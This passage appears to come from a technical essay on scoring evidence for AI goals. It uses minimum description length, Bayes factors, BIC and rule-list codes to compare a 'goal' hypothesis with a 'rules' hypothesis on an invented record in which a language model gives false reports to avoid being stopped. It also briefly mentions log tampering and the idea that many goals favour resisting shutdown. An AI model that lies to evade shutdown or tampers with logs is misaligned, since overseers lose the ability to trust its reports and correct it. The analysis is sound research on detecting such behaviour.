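log₂(161 × C(160, 80)) = 7.3 + 156.0 = 163.3 bits

Guessing by coin toss would take 160 bits. The adjustable rate makes the description 3.3 bits longer because the best-fitting rate is ½ anyway.

Next, give each scenario type its own unknown rate. This is a simple version of the rule hypothesis in which nothing connects what happens in one type with what happens in another. Four types have 18 false reports in 20 runs and four have 2 in 20. C(20, 18) and C(20, 2) are both 190, so every type costs the same:

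log₂(21 × 190) = log₂ 3,990 = 11.96 bits

and 8 × 11.96 = 95.7 bits.

The goal "keep the task from being stopped", together with the default of truthful reporting, fixes the pattern in advance. It predicts false reports in types 1 to 4 and true ones in types 5 to 8, and leaves only one shared error rate unknown. The behavior departs from this pattern in 2 runs of each type, or 16 runs in all, which gives

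log₂(161 × C(160, 16)) = 7.3 + 71.8 = 79.1 bits

The goal pattern leads the eight free rates by 95.7 − 79.1 = 16.6 bits, a Bayes factor of about 98,000 to 1.

The entire 16.6-bit lead is the difference between the two hypotheses' penalties for the settings not being known in advance. Both fit the record equally well. At their best-fitting settings, they give a probability of 90% to the usual response in each type and 10% to the other, and need 75.0 bits. Each free rate has an Occam factor of about 1/6, which adds 2.6 bits, so the eight free rates add 20.7 bits. The single shared error rate adds 4.1 bits. This is more than any one free rate adds, because 160 runs determine the shared rate more precisely than 20 runs determine a free rate.

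A two-part code gives much the same result if the sender states each rate to a sensible precision. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 91%. MacKay notes that, in simple cases, the best length for stating a setting nearly equals the logarithm of its Occam factor. Here, 2.6 bits are enough to pick out one of about six distinguishable rates.

### How much of the lead supports a goal

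Rules with eight free rates are a weak alternative to test the goal hypothesis against. They allow for a model that gives false reports 47% of the time to an operator and 83% of the time to a manager, so the matching error rates would be a coincidence. The goal hypothesis explains the match with a single error rate. But rules could share an error rate too, for instance if all the departures come from randomness in how a language model chooses its words.

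A fairer comparison is with a table that lists whether each scenario type triggers false reports, with the same shared error rate. There are 2⁸ = 256 such tables. If all are equally probable, specifying the right one takes 8 bits. Encoding the data then takes 79.1 bits, the same as under the goal, for a total of 87.1 bits.

| Hypothesis | Left open | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for everything | One rate | 163.3 |
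| Pure chance | Nothing | 160.0 |
| Eight free rates | Eight rates | 95.7 |
| Plain table | Which of 256 tables, and one error rate | 87.1 |
| Fixed goal pattern | One error rate | 79.1 |

The table beats the free rates by 8.6 bits without assuming a goal. More than half of the 16.6-bit lead is therefore evidence that the types share an error rate, and doesn't explain why these four types trigger false reports. Only the remaining 8 bits, or 256 to 1, come from the goal correctly predicting which types would do so.

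The goal's lead is at most 8 bits. If the error rate can be anything from 0 to 1, the table with every entry reversed fits as well at a 90% error rate as the original does at 10%, so averaging over all the tables reduces the lead to 7 bits. Ruling out error rates above one-half restores the eighth bit. The comparison also hasn't yet counted the bits needed to specify this goal among the alternatives. If the analyst had to pick it from 256 equally probable goals, that would take 8 bits and cancel the lead.

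Running the same eight scenario types more often does not raise the limit. If researchers run each type 200 times instead of 20 and find the same proportions, the goal's lead over the free rates grows from 16.6 to 28.1 bits, because each rate now has to match more precisely. Its lead over the table remains 8 bits, because the table still has eight entries. An analyst who compared the goal only with free rates would see the odds rise from 98,000:1 to about 300 million:1, although the extra runs contain no new evidence about a goal.

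New scenario types can raise the limit. Each adds an entry to the table, and the goal hypothesis can gain up to one bit over the table if it predicts the outcome correctly. A few runs are enough to get most of that bit. With a known error rate of 10%, one run that matches the prediction adds 0.85 bits, because its probability is 90% under the goal hypothesis and 50% under an unfilled table entry. A second matching run brings the total to 0.98 bits. If the goal hypothesis is true, two runs on each of 80 new types would favor it over a table by about 59 bits on average. This assumes that rules need a separate entry for every type. One rule whose trigger covers many types could need far fewer bits, depending on how many it takes to state the trigger.

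### Changing the prior on rates

A uniform prior treats a rate of 50% as just as plausible as one of 2%. But a rule such as "when an operator announces a shutdown, give a false report" should apply nearly always or hardly ever, so a prior that favors rates near 0 and 1 seems more reasonable for such rules.

The Beta distribution, a standard family of priors for rates, makes it easy to recompute the scores. In its symmetric form it has one number, a, and the prediction before each run becomes

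(false reports so far + a) / (runs so far + 2a)

A Beta(a, a) prior on the rate of false reports is uniform when a = 1, which puts 20% of the prior probability on rates below 10% or above 90%. With a = ½, that share rises to 41%. With a = 0.1, about 64% of the prior probability lies on rates below 1% or above 99%. After one false report, the probability that the next report is also false is 67% with a = 1, 75% with a = ½ and 92% with a = 0.1.

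| Prior | Eight free rates (bits) | Plain table (bits) | Goal pattern (bits) | Goal's lead over free rates | Goal's lead over table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 95.7 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 16.6 | 8 |
| a = ½ | 95.2 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 16.2 | 8 |
| a = 0.1 | 104.8 | 88.3 | 80.3 | 24.5 | 8 |

Changing a from 1 to ½ barely affects the result, because the two priors give similar weight to rates around 10% and 90%. The third prior puts most of its weight on rates so extreme that 2 exceptions in 20 runs are unlikely. The resulting penalty applies eight times to the free rates and only once to the goal, so the goal's lead grows by about 8 bits even though the record is unchanged.

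*On Bayes factor functions* (2025) explains that when an exact hypothesis is true, the strength of the evidence for it depends largely on how much prior density its rival puts at the same value. An analyst can therefore weaken the free-rate hypothesis by giving it a prior that favors the wrong rates. The most favorable prior in this example would give each type's rate an equal chance of being 10% or 90%. Each type would then take one extra bit to encode, and the free-rate hypothesis would trail a goal with a known 10% error rate by exactly 8 bits. The goal's lead over the table stays at 8 bits under every prior in the comparison because both use the same error rate.

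### The Jeffreys–Lindley effect

The penalty on flexible hypotheses can also reverse the verdict of an ordinary significance test. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace this conflict to the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. In 1935 he compared the hypothesis that two populations share one rate with the hypothesis that each has its own. In the notation used here, with k₁ events in n₁ cases and k₂ in n₂, his Bayes factor for a shared rate is

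(n₁ + 1) C(n₁, k₁) × (n₂ + 1) C(n₂, k₂) / ((n₁ + n₂ + 1) C(n₁ + n₂, k₁ + k₂))

This is simply the uniform-rate formula, used once in the denominator for the pooled data and twice in the numerator for the separate groups.

Suppose two scenario types have 200 runs each, with 14 errors in one and 26 in the other. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.046, which conventionally counts as significant. Jeffreys's formula gives a Bayes factor of 1.8 to 1 in favor of a shared error rate. Now suppose each type has 20,000 runs, with 1,940 errors in one and 2,060 in the other. The p-value is again about 0.046, but the Bayes factor in favor of a shared rate rises to 18 to 1.

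The p-value stays the same because it measures the difference relative to its expected random variation, and both shrank in proportion. The separate-rates hypothesis fares worse with more data. It allowed for differences of 20 or 50 percentage points, but the observed difference is 0.6. As the number of runs grows, a shrinking part of the hypothesis's prior range fits the data acceptably, so its average performance falls and the Bayes factor against it grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs.

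Jeffreys thought such conflicts would be "very rare" in practice. The statistician Dennis Lindley made them famous in 1957. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, calculates that a result just significant at the 5% level gives the exact null hypothesis a posterior probability of 95% when there are 16,816 observations, assuming equal prior odds and a common default prior. That is a large number for a laboratory experiment, but an automated test of a language model could reach it.

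Lovric also distinguishes the Jeffreys–Lindley effect, in which the data grow while the prior stays fixed, from what Lovric calls Bartlett's anomaly, which statisticians often confuse with it. In the anomaly, the prior on the flexible hypothesis gets vaguer while the data stay fixed, until the simple hypothesis wins regardless of the data. This can affect test records even though rates must lie between 0 and 1, because an analyst may place the prior on the log-odds of a false report. Log-odds have no limits, and a very wide prior on them puts most of its weight on rates close to 0 or 1. The prior with a = 0.1 is an example, and as a falls toward 0, the goal's lead over the free rates grows without limit.

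Statisticians disagree about what causes the Jeffreys–Lindley effect. Lovric blames the assumption that a quantity has exactly one value, and recommends testing whether it lies within a margin that matters in practice. Wagenmakers and Ly argue that the effect appears even without an exact value, whenever the skeptic's prior is more concentrated around zero difference than the rival's. The positions are partly compatible, because Lovric replaces the ordinary significance test with one that also includes a margin, while Wagenmakers and Ly keep the ordinary test. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, support for a hypothesis that allows small differences has an upper limit, however many observations there are.

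For language models, it seems more realistic to let the shared-rate hypothesis allow differences of a percentage point or two, since nobody expects an operator's question and an auditor's question to produce exactly the same error rate. With that allowance, the hypothesis's lead over separate rates will eventually stop growing. Under either version of the hypothesis, a statistically significant difference between two scenario types is poor evidence of separate rules, especially in a very large test.

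### When BIC is a poor substitute

Averaging over all the settings can be difficult for complicated hypotheses, so analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead. It requires only the best fit, the number of adjustable settings k and the number of observations n. Expressed in bits, the score is

−log₂ P(data | best-fitting settings) + (k/2) × log₂ n

Akaike's score, which Sober applied to the chimpanzee experiments, gives each parameter the same penalty regardless of how much data there is. BIC's penalty per parameter grows with the data, which roughly tracks the shrinking Occam factor. *Approximate Bayes factors for unit root testing* (2021) notes that the error in this approximation generally does not disappear with more data, though it becomes small relative to the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The error does shrink toward zero if the prior carries about as much information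 as one observation.

For the invented record, BIC gives the goal pattern 75.0 + ½ × log₂ 160 = 78.7 bits, close to the exact 79.1. The eight free rates are harder to score because it is unclear what the sample size n should be. If n is all 160 runs, they take 104.3 bits, so the goal pattern's description is shorter by 25.6 bits, which gives odds of about 52 million to 1 in its favor. If n is the 20 runs that bear on each rate, they take 92.3 bits, and the difference is 13.6 bits, or about 13,000 to 1. The exact odds, 98,000 to 1, lie between these two results.

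*Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021) notes that BIC assumes independent observations from a single distribution, so n has no clear meaning when the data come in groups. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) finds that in data with two levels, such as runs within scenario types, the right penalty for a parameter depends on its level. This supports using n = 20 for the separate rates and n = 160 for the shared error rate. One could also estimate an effective sample size, but *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2013) cautions that this number results from an arbitrary choice of prior.

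BIC also fails when the best-fitting value is at the edge of its range. If a rule produced false reports in 20 runs out of 20, the exact length would be log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits, while BIC gives 2.2 bits. A rule could plausibly apply every time, and across eight types the error would add up to about 18 bits. *Bayesian Analysis of Multiway Tables in Association Studies* (2012) reports that BIC also fails when constraints tie parameters together or when the prior changes with the sample size.

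The most serious problem with using BIC to compare goals with rules is that it doesn't penalize choices between separate alternatives. The plain table has one adjustable rate, just like the goal pattern, so BIC gives both 78.7 bits. It adds nothing for choosing one table out of 256, although that choice is the only difference between the two hypotheses on this record. An analyst who uses BIC has to add the 8 bits for that choice separately.

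### Which penalties people notice

Hypotheses with the same number of settings can differ in complexity, as Grünwald also emphasizes. A more detailed approximation than BIC has four penalties. The first, dimensionality, depends on the number of settings and is the only one BIC includes. The second, the boundary penalty, applies when the best fit is at the edge of the allowed range. The third, volume, measures how many distinguishable predictions the hypothesis can make. The fourth, robustness, depends on the shape of the hypothesis around its best fit.

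An online experiment with 202 participants measured how strongly people respond to each penalty. In every trial, a participant saw two shapes and ten dots scattered around a hidden point on one of the shapes. The participant then chose the shape they thought contained the point. One shape was more flexible than the other, for example a line instead of a single spot. The researchers scaled the results so that 0 meant ignoring a penalty and 1 meant giving it the weight an ideal Bayesian would.

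| Penalty | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 4.66 |
| Robustness | 2.21 |
| Boundary | 1.12 |
| Volume | 0.23 |

Participants gave the number of settings (dimensionality) far too much weight and almost ignored volume. Their weights varied a good deal, and those further from the ideal weights tended to make more mistakes, most clearly for dimensionality and robustness. Another group of 201 people was told to pick the shape closest to the center of the dots, which makes flexibility irrelevant. They showed much the same preference for the simpler shape, although their weight for dimensionality was lower, at 2.29. Artificial neural networks trained on this task gave the penalties almost no weight.

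Judging dots is very different from judging transcripts, so the weights may not carry over. If the tendency does, someone who compares one goal with eight rules by eye will mostly count the rules and pay too little attention to how much each could have varied. A rule that could produce false reports with any frequency would then look as complex as a rule limited to "nearly always" or "hardly ever", although the difference in flexibility amounts to several bits on the invented record.

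## Counting the bits for each rule's trigger

The plain table needed only 8 bits to state which situations trigger false reports, because it gave a yes or no for each of eight fixed scenario types. Rules usually don't start from a fixed list. To write a rule such as "if an operator announces a shutdown, give a false report", the analyst has to pick the trigger from a vocabulary of features that might have mattered, and stating that choice takes bits. If the analyst doesn't count those bits, a long enough list of rules will fit any record and still look as simple as a single rule.

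### A two-part code for rule lists

Proença and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, used description length to decide how many rules a set of data justifies. In a rule list, the first rule whose trigger fits a case supplies the prediction, and a default at the end covers cases that no trigger fits. The sender and receiver both know the features of each case, so the message only has to contain the rules and the outcomes.

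The rules take

L(R) = L_N(number of rules) + Σ [L_N(number of conditions) + number of conditions × log₂(vocabulary size)]

where the sum runs over the rules. Each condition costs log₂ of the vocabulary size because every feature gets a codeword of the same length. L_N is a code for whole numbers that has no upper limit:

L_N(i) = log₂ 2.865 + log₂ i + log₂ log₂ i + …, keeping only the positive terms

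It takes 1.52 bits to state the number 1, 2.52 bits for 2 and 4.52 bits for 4. The constant 2.865 makes the probabilities of all the whole numbers add up to 1.

Their worked example sorts 101 zoo animals into seven classes, using 35 yes-or-no features. The list has four rules with one condition each. Animals without a backbone are invertebrates or bugs, those that do not breathe are nearly all fish, those with feathers are birds, and those that give no milk are reptiles or amphibians. The default is mammal. Since log₂ 35 = 5.13, the rules take

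4.52 + 4 × (1.52 + 5.13) = 31.12 bits

For the data, each rule starts out ignorant of the class proportions among its animals and learns them along the way. The next animal belongs to a given class with probability

(animals of that class so far + 1) / (animals so far + 7)

which is the seven-outcome version of the formula for false reports. The first rule covers 10 invertebrates and 8 bugs, whose classes take 32.46 bits. Adding the other three rules and the default gives 110.36 bits for the data, and the total is 141.48 bits.

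Applying the same formula to all 101 animals at once, with no rules, gives 255.5 bits. The rules therefore take 31 bits to state and save 145. The list classifies only 87% of test animals correctly, partly because it never separates invertebrates from bugs. Another rule could separate them, but it would be worth adding only if it saved more bits than it took to state.

### One trigger or four

Suppose the analyst of the invented record fixes a vocabulary of 32 yes-or-no features of test situations before the runs, including one for each of the eight situations, such as "an operator announces a shutdown". Every rule produces the same response, a false report, so the response needs no bits. A trigger with one condition then takes 1.52 + log₂ 32 = 6.52 bits.

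Four rules, one for each scenario type with frequent false reports, take 4.52 + 4 × 6.52 = 30.6 bits. If the vocabulary also includes the feature "the task is about to be stopped", one rule can replace all four and takes 1.52 + 6.52 = 8.0 bits. Both lists make the same predictions for all 160 runs. With one shared error rate, the data add 79.1 bits to each.

| Rules | Trigger bits, 32 features | Total | Trigger bits, 1,024 features | Total |
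|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four triggers | 30.6 | 109.7 | 50.6 | 129.7 |
| One trigger | 8.0 | 87.1 | 13.0 | 92.1 |

With 32 features, the single trigger leads by 22.6 bits, or about 6 million to 1. With 1,024 features, each condition takes 10 bits instead of 5, and the lead grows to 37.6 bits because the longer list has four conditions and the single trigger has one. Proença and van Leeuwen's own code also encodes a separate rate for each rule and for the default. With 32 features, that raises the totals to 119.5 bits for the longer list and 90.2 bits for the single trigger.

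This lead is not evidence for a goal, since both lists are versions of the rule hypothesis. It does show how much the comparison depends on which features the rules can use. If "the task is about to be stopped" is on the list of features, the rule hypothesis needs 87.1 bits, the same as the plain table. If it is missing, the rule hypothesis needs 109.7 bits in this code, more than the 95.7 bits for the eight free rates. The fixed goal pattern needs 79.1 bits, 8.0 fewer than the single trigger, which is exactly the number of bits used to specify the trigger. The goal has that lead only because its total does not yet include the bits needed to describe the goal itself.

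If the vocabulary lacks "the task is about to be stopped" but has "someone in authority is speaking" and "someone announces an ending", a rule's trigger can combine those two conditions. The whole list then takes 1.52 + 2.52 + 10 = 14.0 bits, which is 6 bits more than with the single feature but 16.6 fewer than with four separate triggers.

The choice of code for whole numbers matters much less. Grünwald gives a simpler one that encodes the number k in 2 log₂ k + 1 bits. With this code and 32 features, the four triggers take 29 bits and the single trigger takes 7, so the difference is 22 bits instead of 22.6.

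An analyst cannot give every trigger a short description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the general limit that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, because each codeword uses up some of the available strings. For example, no code can give more than 256 rule lists a length of 8 bits or less. But an analyst can still shorten one favored trigger with little effect on the rest. Giving "the task is about to be stopped" a three-bit name would lengthen the name of each of the other 31 features only from 5 bits to about 5.1. Giving all the features names of equal length prevents the analyst from favoring the trigger that later turns out to matter.

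### When a trigger pays for itself

A rule belongs in the list once it saves more bits on the data than its trigger takes to encode. If the default is truthful reporting and the error rate is 10%, a false report has a probability of 10% without the rule and takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to encode. A rule that predicts the false report raises its probability to 90% and shortens the encoding to 0.15 bits, saving log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits for each false report it predicts.

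Two false reports save 6.34 bits, slightly less than the 6.52 bits needed to encode the trigger. A third brings the saving to 9.51 bits, so the rule now shortens the total description. Stating that the list has one more rule adds at most 1.5 bits, so three runs are still enough. Each truthful report where the rule predicted a false one adds back 3.17 bits, so the saving depends on the number of matching runs minus the number of mismatches.

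With an error rate of ε, each matching run saves log₂((1 − ε)/ε) bits, so the break-even point depends heavily on how reliable the behavior is.

| Error rate | Bits saved per matching run | Net matches needed, 32 features | Net matches needed, 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.63 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 3 | 4 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 4 | 6 |
| 30% | 1.22 | 6 | 10 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 12 | 20 |

In the invented record, each of the first four scenario types has 18 matches and 2 mismatches. The net 16 matches save 50.7 bits per type, far more than it takes to state each rule. As with the plain table, extra runs of the same types do not change the comparison between one trigger and four, but a new kind of situation does. If a fifth person threatened to stop the task and the model gave false reports, the longer list would need another rule of about 7.3 bits, while the single trigger would already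 cover the case.

The break-even point also depends on what the description predicted before the new rule was added. If the default gives true and false reports a probability of ½ each, a matching run saves only 0.85 bits, so it takes eight matching runs to offset a 6.52-bit trigger.

This can make a search algorithm that adds one rule at a time stop too early. Proença and van Leeuwen's algorithm, Classy, adds rules this way until no further rule shortens the description. Suppose the invented record has 1,024 features but none for "the task is about to be stopped", and each available trigger covers only a single scenario type. Classy starts with one rate of false reports for the whole record, which is about ½. Adding a rule for the operator's shutdown would lengthen the description from 163.3 to 166.9 bits, so the search would end with no rules, even though all four rules together, each with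 its own rate, would shorten it to 139.5 bits. Classy does not guarantee the shortest list, and neither does the newer search in Yang and van Leeuwen's *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), which explains that an exact search is infeasible. An analyst who finds no good list of rules may just have searched badly, which matters if the rival hypothesis is a goal that the analyst wrote by hand.

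### Order and wasted codewords

A rule list puts its rules in order, and sometimes the order matters. One of Yang and van Leeuwen's examples predicts flight delays. The first rule gives winter flights in snow a 72% chance of delay, and the second gives evening departures from large hubs a 35% chance. A flight that leaves a large hub on a snowy December evening satisfies both. In a list, only the first matching rule applies, so the second rule's condition means "an evening departure from a large hub, unless it is winter and snowing".

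The four triggers in the invented record never overlap, because each run belongs to one scenario type. All 4! = 24 orders of the rules therefore give the same predictions, but the list code has a separate codeword for each order when one would be enough. Yang and van Leeuwen correct for this by subtracting log₂(K!) bits from the length of a set of K rules, because the probability of the set is the sum of the probabilities of all its orders, which is K! times the probability of any one order.

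For four rules, the correction is log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits, which shortens the description of the triggers from 30.6 to 26.0 bits. The correction is zero for a single rule, 9.5 bits for six rules and 15.3 bits for eight, so leaving it out biases the comparison against long sets of rules, by a factor of 24 in this example. If order matters, as it does for the flight rules in a list, the correction would be a mistake. Yang and van Leeuwen make order irrelevant by giving a case that satisfies several rules the pooled rate of all the cases that satisfy any of them. No rule then takes priority, and overlapping rules that disagree lead to worse predictions.

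A code wastes codewords if its implied probabilities add up to much less than 1, which makes every description longer than it has to be. According to Yang and van Leeuwen, this can happen in older rule-learning programs such as RIPPER and C4.5, whose designers chose codes largely by intuition. In a test record, the waste is usually in the code for the rule hypothesis, because that hypothesis has more parts to describe.

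Encoding the order of conditions within a trigger can waste codewords in the same way. "An auditor is present and the deadline is near" means the same as "the deadline is near and an auditor is present", but Proença and van Leeuwen's formula reserves a codeword for each. Their formula uses 15 bits to choose three features out of 32, while choosing them as an unordered set takes log₂ C(32, 3) ≈ 12.3 bits.

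A vocabulary that includes features that never vary also wastes bits. Yang and van Leeuwen leave out any threshold that would make a rule cover no cases. They can do this because the receiver already knows the features of every case and can leave out the same thresholds. If 12 of the 32 features appear in none of the eight scenario types, the analyst can drop them and encode each condition in log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. The analyst may use the situations, but not the model's responses, to shorten the vocabulary.

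Even careful codes can disagree widely. Yang and van Leeuwen treat every number of conditions from 1 up to the number of features as equally probable, so with 32 features, stating that a trigger has one condition takes 5 bits. Choosing the feature takes another 5, and stating whether it must be present or absent takes 1 more. A one-condition trigger therefore takes 11 bits instead of 6.52. With the correction for order in both codes, the description with one trigger is shorter than the description with four by 31.4 bits in their code and by 18.0 in Proença and van Leeuwen's. The results differ by 13.4 bits, a factor of about 11,000 in the odds, and nothing in the record favors either code. Because the choice of code is partly arbitrary, an analyst should score the rules with several plausible codes and report the range.

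### Features invented after seeing the data

The most serious mistake is to read the transcripts first and then add a feature that explains them. Suppose the vocabulary has 32 features and none of them separates scenario types 1 to 4 from the rest. The analyst notices the pattern, adds "situations like types 1 to 4" as a 33rd feature, and describes the whole record with a single trigger of about 8 bits. That count is too low because it leaves out the new feature's definition, which the receiver also needs. Specifying which of the eight types the feature covers takes another 8 bits, one per type.

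A published list of features can understate how many bits a condition takes to specify. If the analyst considered a thousand possible features and kept the one that fitted, the condition takes about 10 bits, even if only 32 features appear in the list. Grünwald warns of a related danger when the code can change with the amount of data. An analyst who adds a feature for every new anomaly will end up with rules that fit perfectly, however long the testing goes on.

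The simplest protection is to fix the vocabulary before the runs, or to have someone who has not seen the outcomes draw it up. If a new feature is necessary, the analyst can include its definition in the message. *SEQRET* (Siji, Cüppers and colleagues, 2025) does this for event sequences, which are records of events in order. Its rules have the form "after this pattern of events, expect that one". The message first defines every pattern longer than one event, and the rules then refer to those definitions.

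With 32 kinds of event, defining a two-event pattern such as "a warning, then a shutdown notice" takes 2.52 + 10 = 12.5 bits. Once the pattern is in the list, a rule can use it as a trigger for about 5 bits. If the model responds to the same pattern by lying in some tests and tampering with logs in others, the two rules share one definition. Rules with a shared trigger therefore take fewer bits than rules with unrelated triggers, as they should, and this brings the description length of the rule hypothesis somewhat closer to that of a goal.

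Leaving out the trigger bits is a cruder version of the same mistake. An analyst might write four rules in plain English, count only the 79.1 bits for the data, and report a tie with the fixed goal pattern. The four triggers should have added 30.6 bits, or 26.0 if their order doesn't matter. It is equally easy to make the opposite mistake of counting bits for every trigger but none for the goal. This favors the goal, and the bias grows with the number of test situations.

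### Charging twice

Some analysts leave bits out of the total, while others count the same bits twice. In Proença and van Leeuwen's code, the message doesn't state each rule's class proportions separately. The 110.36 bits for the zoo data already include the bits needed to learn them. Yang and van Leeuwen make the same point about their own code, in which the code length of the data implicitly covers the unknown probabilities.

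The marginal likelihoods of the invented record work in the same way. The 95.7 bits for eight free rates include 20.7 bits for not knowing the rates in advance, and the 79.1 bits for the goal pattern include 4.1 bits for not knowing the shared error rate. If an analyst also adds the BIC penalty, which is ½ log₂ 20 = 2.2 bits for each free rate and ½ log₂ 160 = 3.7 bits for the shared error rate, the total for the free rates rises to 113.0 bits and the total for the goal pattern to 82.8. The goal pattern's lead then grows from 16.6 to 30.2 bits, and the extra 13.6 bits, a factor of about 13,000, come entirely from penalizing the unknown rates twice.

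Stating a rate is fine if the code for the data then uses the stated rate. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) does this, using a close relative of minimum description length. The message includes the number of cases that the rules cover and two rates, one for those cases and one for the others. Each rate takes fewer bits if it is close to what the analyst expected.

Stating the error rate explicitly can waste bits. For the goal pattern, one could state that 16 of the 160 runs were exceptions, which takes log₂ 161 = 7.3 bits, and then encode the runs with a 10% error rate, which takes 75.0 bits. The total of 82.4 bits is 3.3 more than the marginal likelihood gives, because the code for the runs reserves codewords for other numbers of exceptions, such as 15 or 17, even though the receiver already knows there are exactly 16. Encoding only which 16 runs were exceptions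 takes 71.8 bits and brings the total back to 79.1.

Trigger bits can be added to the code length from a marginal likelihood, provided that the marginal likelihood averages only over the rates. Grünwald recommends stating explicitly which model is in use and letting the code for the data cover the unknown settings within it. For a rule list, that means stating the triggers and averaging over the rates. If the analyst has also averaged over all possible triggers, the total already includes the trigger bits, and adding them would count them twice.

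### How two-part codes relate to Bayes factors

For a hypothesis with a single version and no unknown settings, a two-part code and Bayes' rule give the same result. They differ when a hypothesis has many versions, as the rule hypothesis does. A two-part code uses only the version with the shortest total description, while a marginal likelihood adds up the contributions of all the versions. Grünwald shows that, with the same prior, the Bayesian description is never longer than the two-part one, and is strictly shorter whenever more than one version gives the data nonzero probability.

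The two-part code and the marginal likelihood can give very different lengths when features overlap in meaning. Eight scenario types can be divided into "rule applies" and "rule does not apply" in only 256 ways, so a vocabulary of 1,024 features must contain many that pick out exactly the same types. Suppose that each of the original 32 features has 32 near-synonyms, such as "the task is about to be stopped" and "the job is about to be ended". A two-part code must specify one of them, so a single trigger takes 13.0 bits. The marginal likelihood adds the probabilities of all 32 equivalent rules, which reduces the length by log₂ 32 = 5 bits, back to 8.0. For four triggers, the reduction is 20 bits, which brings the length back to 30.6.

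Extra vocabulary therefore lengthens a Bayesian description only if the new features make different predictions. The 15-bit increase in the single trigger's lead, from 22.6 to 37.6 bits, would disappear if the larger vocabulary consisted of synonyms. An analyst using a two-part code can get much the same result by merging features that pick out the same scenario types before counting them, as long as the merging does not depend on how the model responded. Features that are synonyms on this record might pick out different scenarios in a new test, so the merged features are interchangeable only for scoring the existing runs.

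### Predicting each case from earlier ones

The sequential formula for false reports is a prequential code (from "predictive" and "sequential"). It encodes each outcome using a probability predicted from the earlier outcomes. With a uniform prior on the rate, the total length equals the negative log of the marginal likelihood, whatever the order of the runs.

The "+1" in the formula is essential. Grünwald considers a code that predicts with raw frequencies instead. If the first two outcomes are both 0, this code gives 1 a probability of zero, so a 1 on the third trial would take infinitely many bits to encode. The same would happen if a rule produced false reports in its first two runs and later a truthful one.

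Siji and colleagues use prequential codes to track how often a rule fails. Each time a rule's trigger occurs, the message records a hit if the expected response follows and a miss otherwise. Further codes record any delay before the response and any gaps within it, which would help with an agent that gives its false report several steps after a threat. An analyst who collects only the hits can make almost any rule look reliable. In the invented record, the trigger "the task is about to be stopped" has 72 hits and 8 misses, which take 41.1 bits to encode with a uniform prior on the hit rate. Eighty hits would have taken 6.3 bits, so the misses add almost 35 bits.

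Before accepting a new rule, Siji and colleagues also check whether the saving could be due to chance. They use the general form of the bound for coin tosses. If the existing description were correct, a new one fixed in advance would save k or more bits with a probability of at most 2^(−k). The required saving has to rise with the number of rules tried, unless the trigger bits already account for the search.

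Prequential codes also work for hypotheses that nobody can write down as a short list. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies them to neural networks. The sender and receiver agree on a network and a training procedure, and the sender encodes each new batch of labels with a network trained on the earlier batches. The receiver can repeat the training after decoding each batch, so the message never includes the network's parameters. The regret is the number of extra bits this takes compared with encoding all the labels with the final network, and it serves as the model's description length. On two standard image datasets, its correlations with generalization error were above 0.9. The 4.1 bits for the shared error rate and the 20.7 bits for the eight free rates are regrets of the same kind.

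An analyst could have a program learn rules from the earlier runs of a test record and predict the later ones. The program would predict badly until it found each trigger, and those errors would already account for the trigger's bits, so adding separate bits for the trigger would again count them twice. The vocabulary would still matter, since it determines which triggers the program can find and which it tests first.

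How often the program updates its rules can distort the result. Suppose it updates only after finishing each scenario type, uses a 10% error rate, and has no feature that connects one kind of threat with another. In the first scenario type where the manager is about to cancel the project, it predicts truthful reports for all 20 runs, so encoding them takes 60.1 bits instead of the 9.4 needed with a correct prediction. Over four such types, the program uses about 203 more bits than it would if given the rules in advance. A learner that averaged over all rule lists and updated after every run would use at most 30.6 extra bits, the number needed to state the four triggers. The remaining 172 bits or so would come from slow updating and would not be evidence for a goal.

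## Setting the prior over goals

The goal pattern's 8-bit lead over the plain table does not yet account for the bits needed to specify the goal, which equal −log₂ of the goal's prior probability. Analysts can set that probability by giving equal weight to every goal on a list, by measuring the goal's length in a stated vocabulary or a programming language, or by asking which goals training is likely to produce.

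### Equal weight over a list

The simplest method is to list N candidate goals before the runs and give each a probability of 1/N. Stating the goal then takes log₂ N bits. With 16 goals, that is 4 bits, so the goal hypothesis needs 83.1 bits in total. This is 4 bits fewer than the plain table's 87.1, which favors the goal hypothesis by 16 to 1. With 1,000 goals, stating the goal takes about 10 bits. The total for the same record rises to 89.1 bits, 2 more than the table needs, which favors the table by 4 to 1.

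These figures assume that only one goal on the list predicts the observed pattern. If several do, the marginal likelihood adds up their contributions, as it does for triggers that are near-synonyms. Suppose the list of 1,000 also includes "finish the job", "stay in operation" and "keep control of the project", and that each predicts false reports in the same four scenario types. The four goals together have a prior probability of 1 in 250, which adds 8.0 bits to the description length, so the goal hypothesis ties with the table. Goals that predict a different pattern contribute almost nothing, because even a goal that is wrong about one scenario type needs 119.2 bits to encode the data, 40 more than a goal that predicts the observed pattern. The goal hypothesis therefore beats the plain table if more than 1/256 of the prior weight is on goals that predict this pattern.

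That share may be larger than it looks, because many different goals give a model reason to avoid being stopped. Xu and Rivera found something similar when they compared optimized with random behavior in small random worlds with ten states and four actions. The clearest difference was how often an action led straight back to the same state. Policies that their classifier rated as more goal-directed returned to the same state less often and could reach more states. If many goals favor keeping options open, a broad prior over goals will put considerable weight on resisting shutdown.

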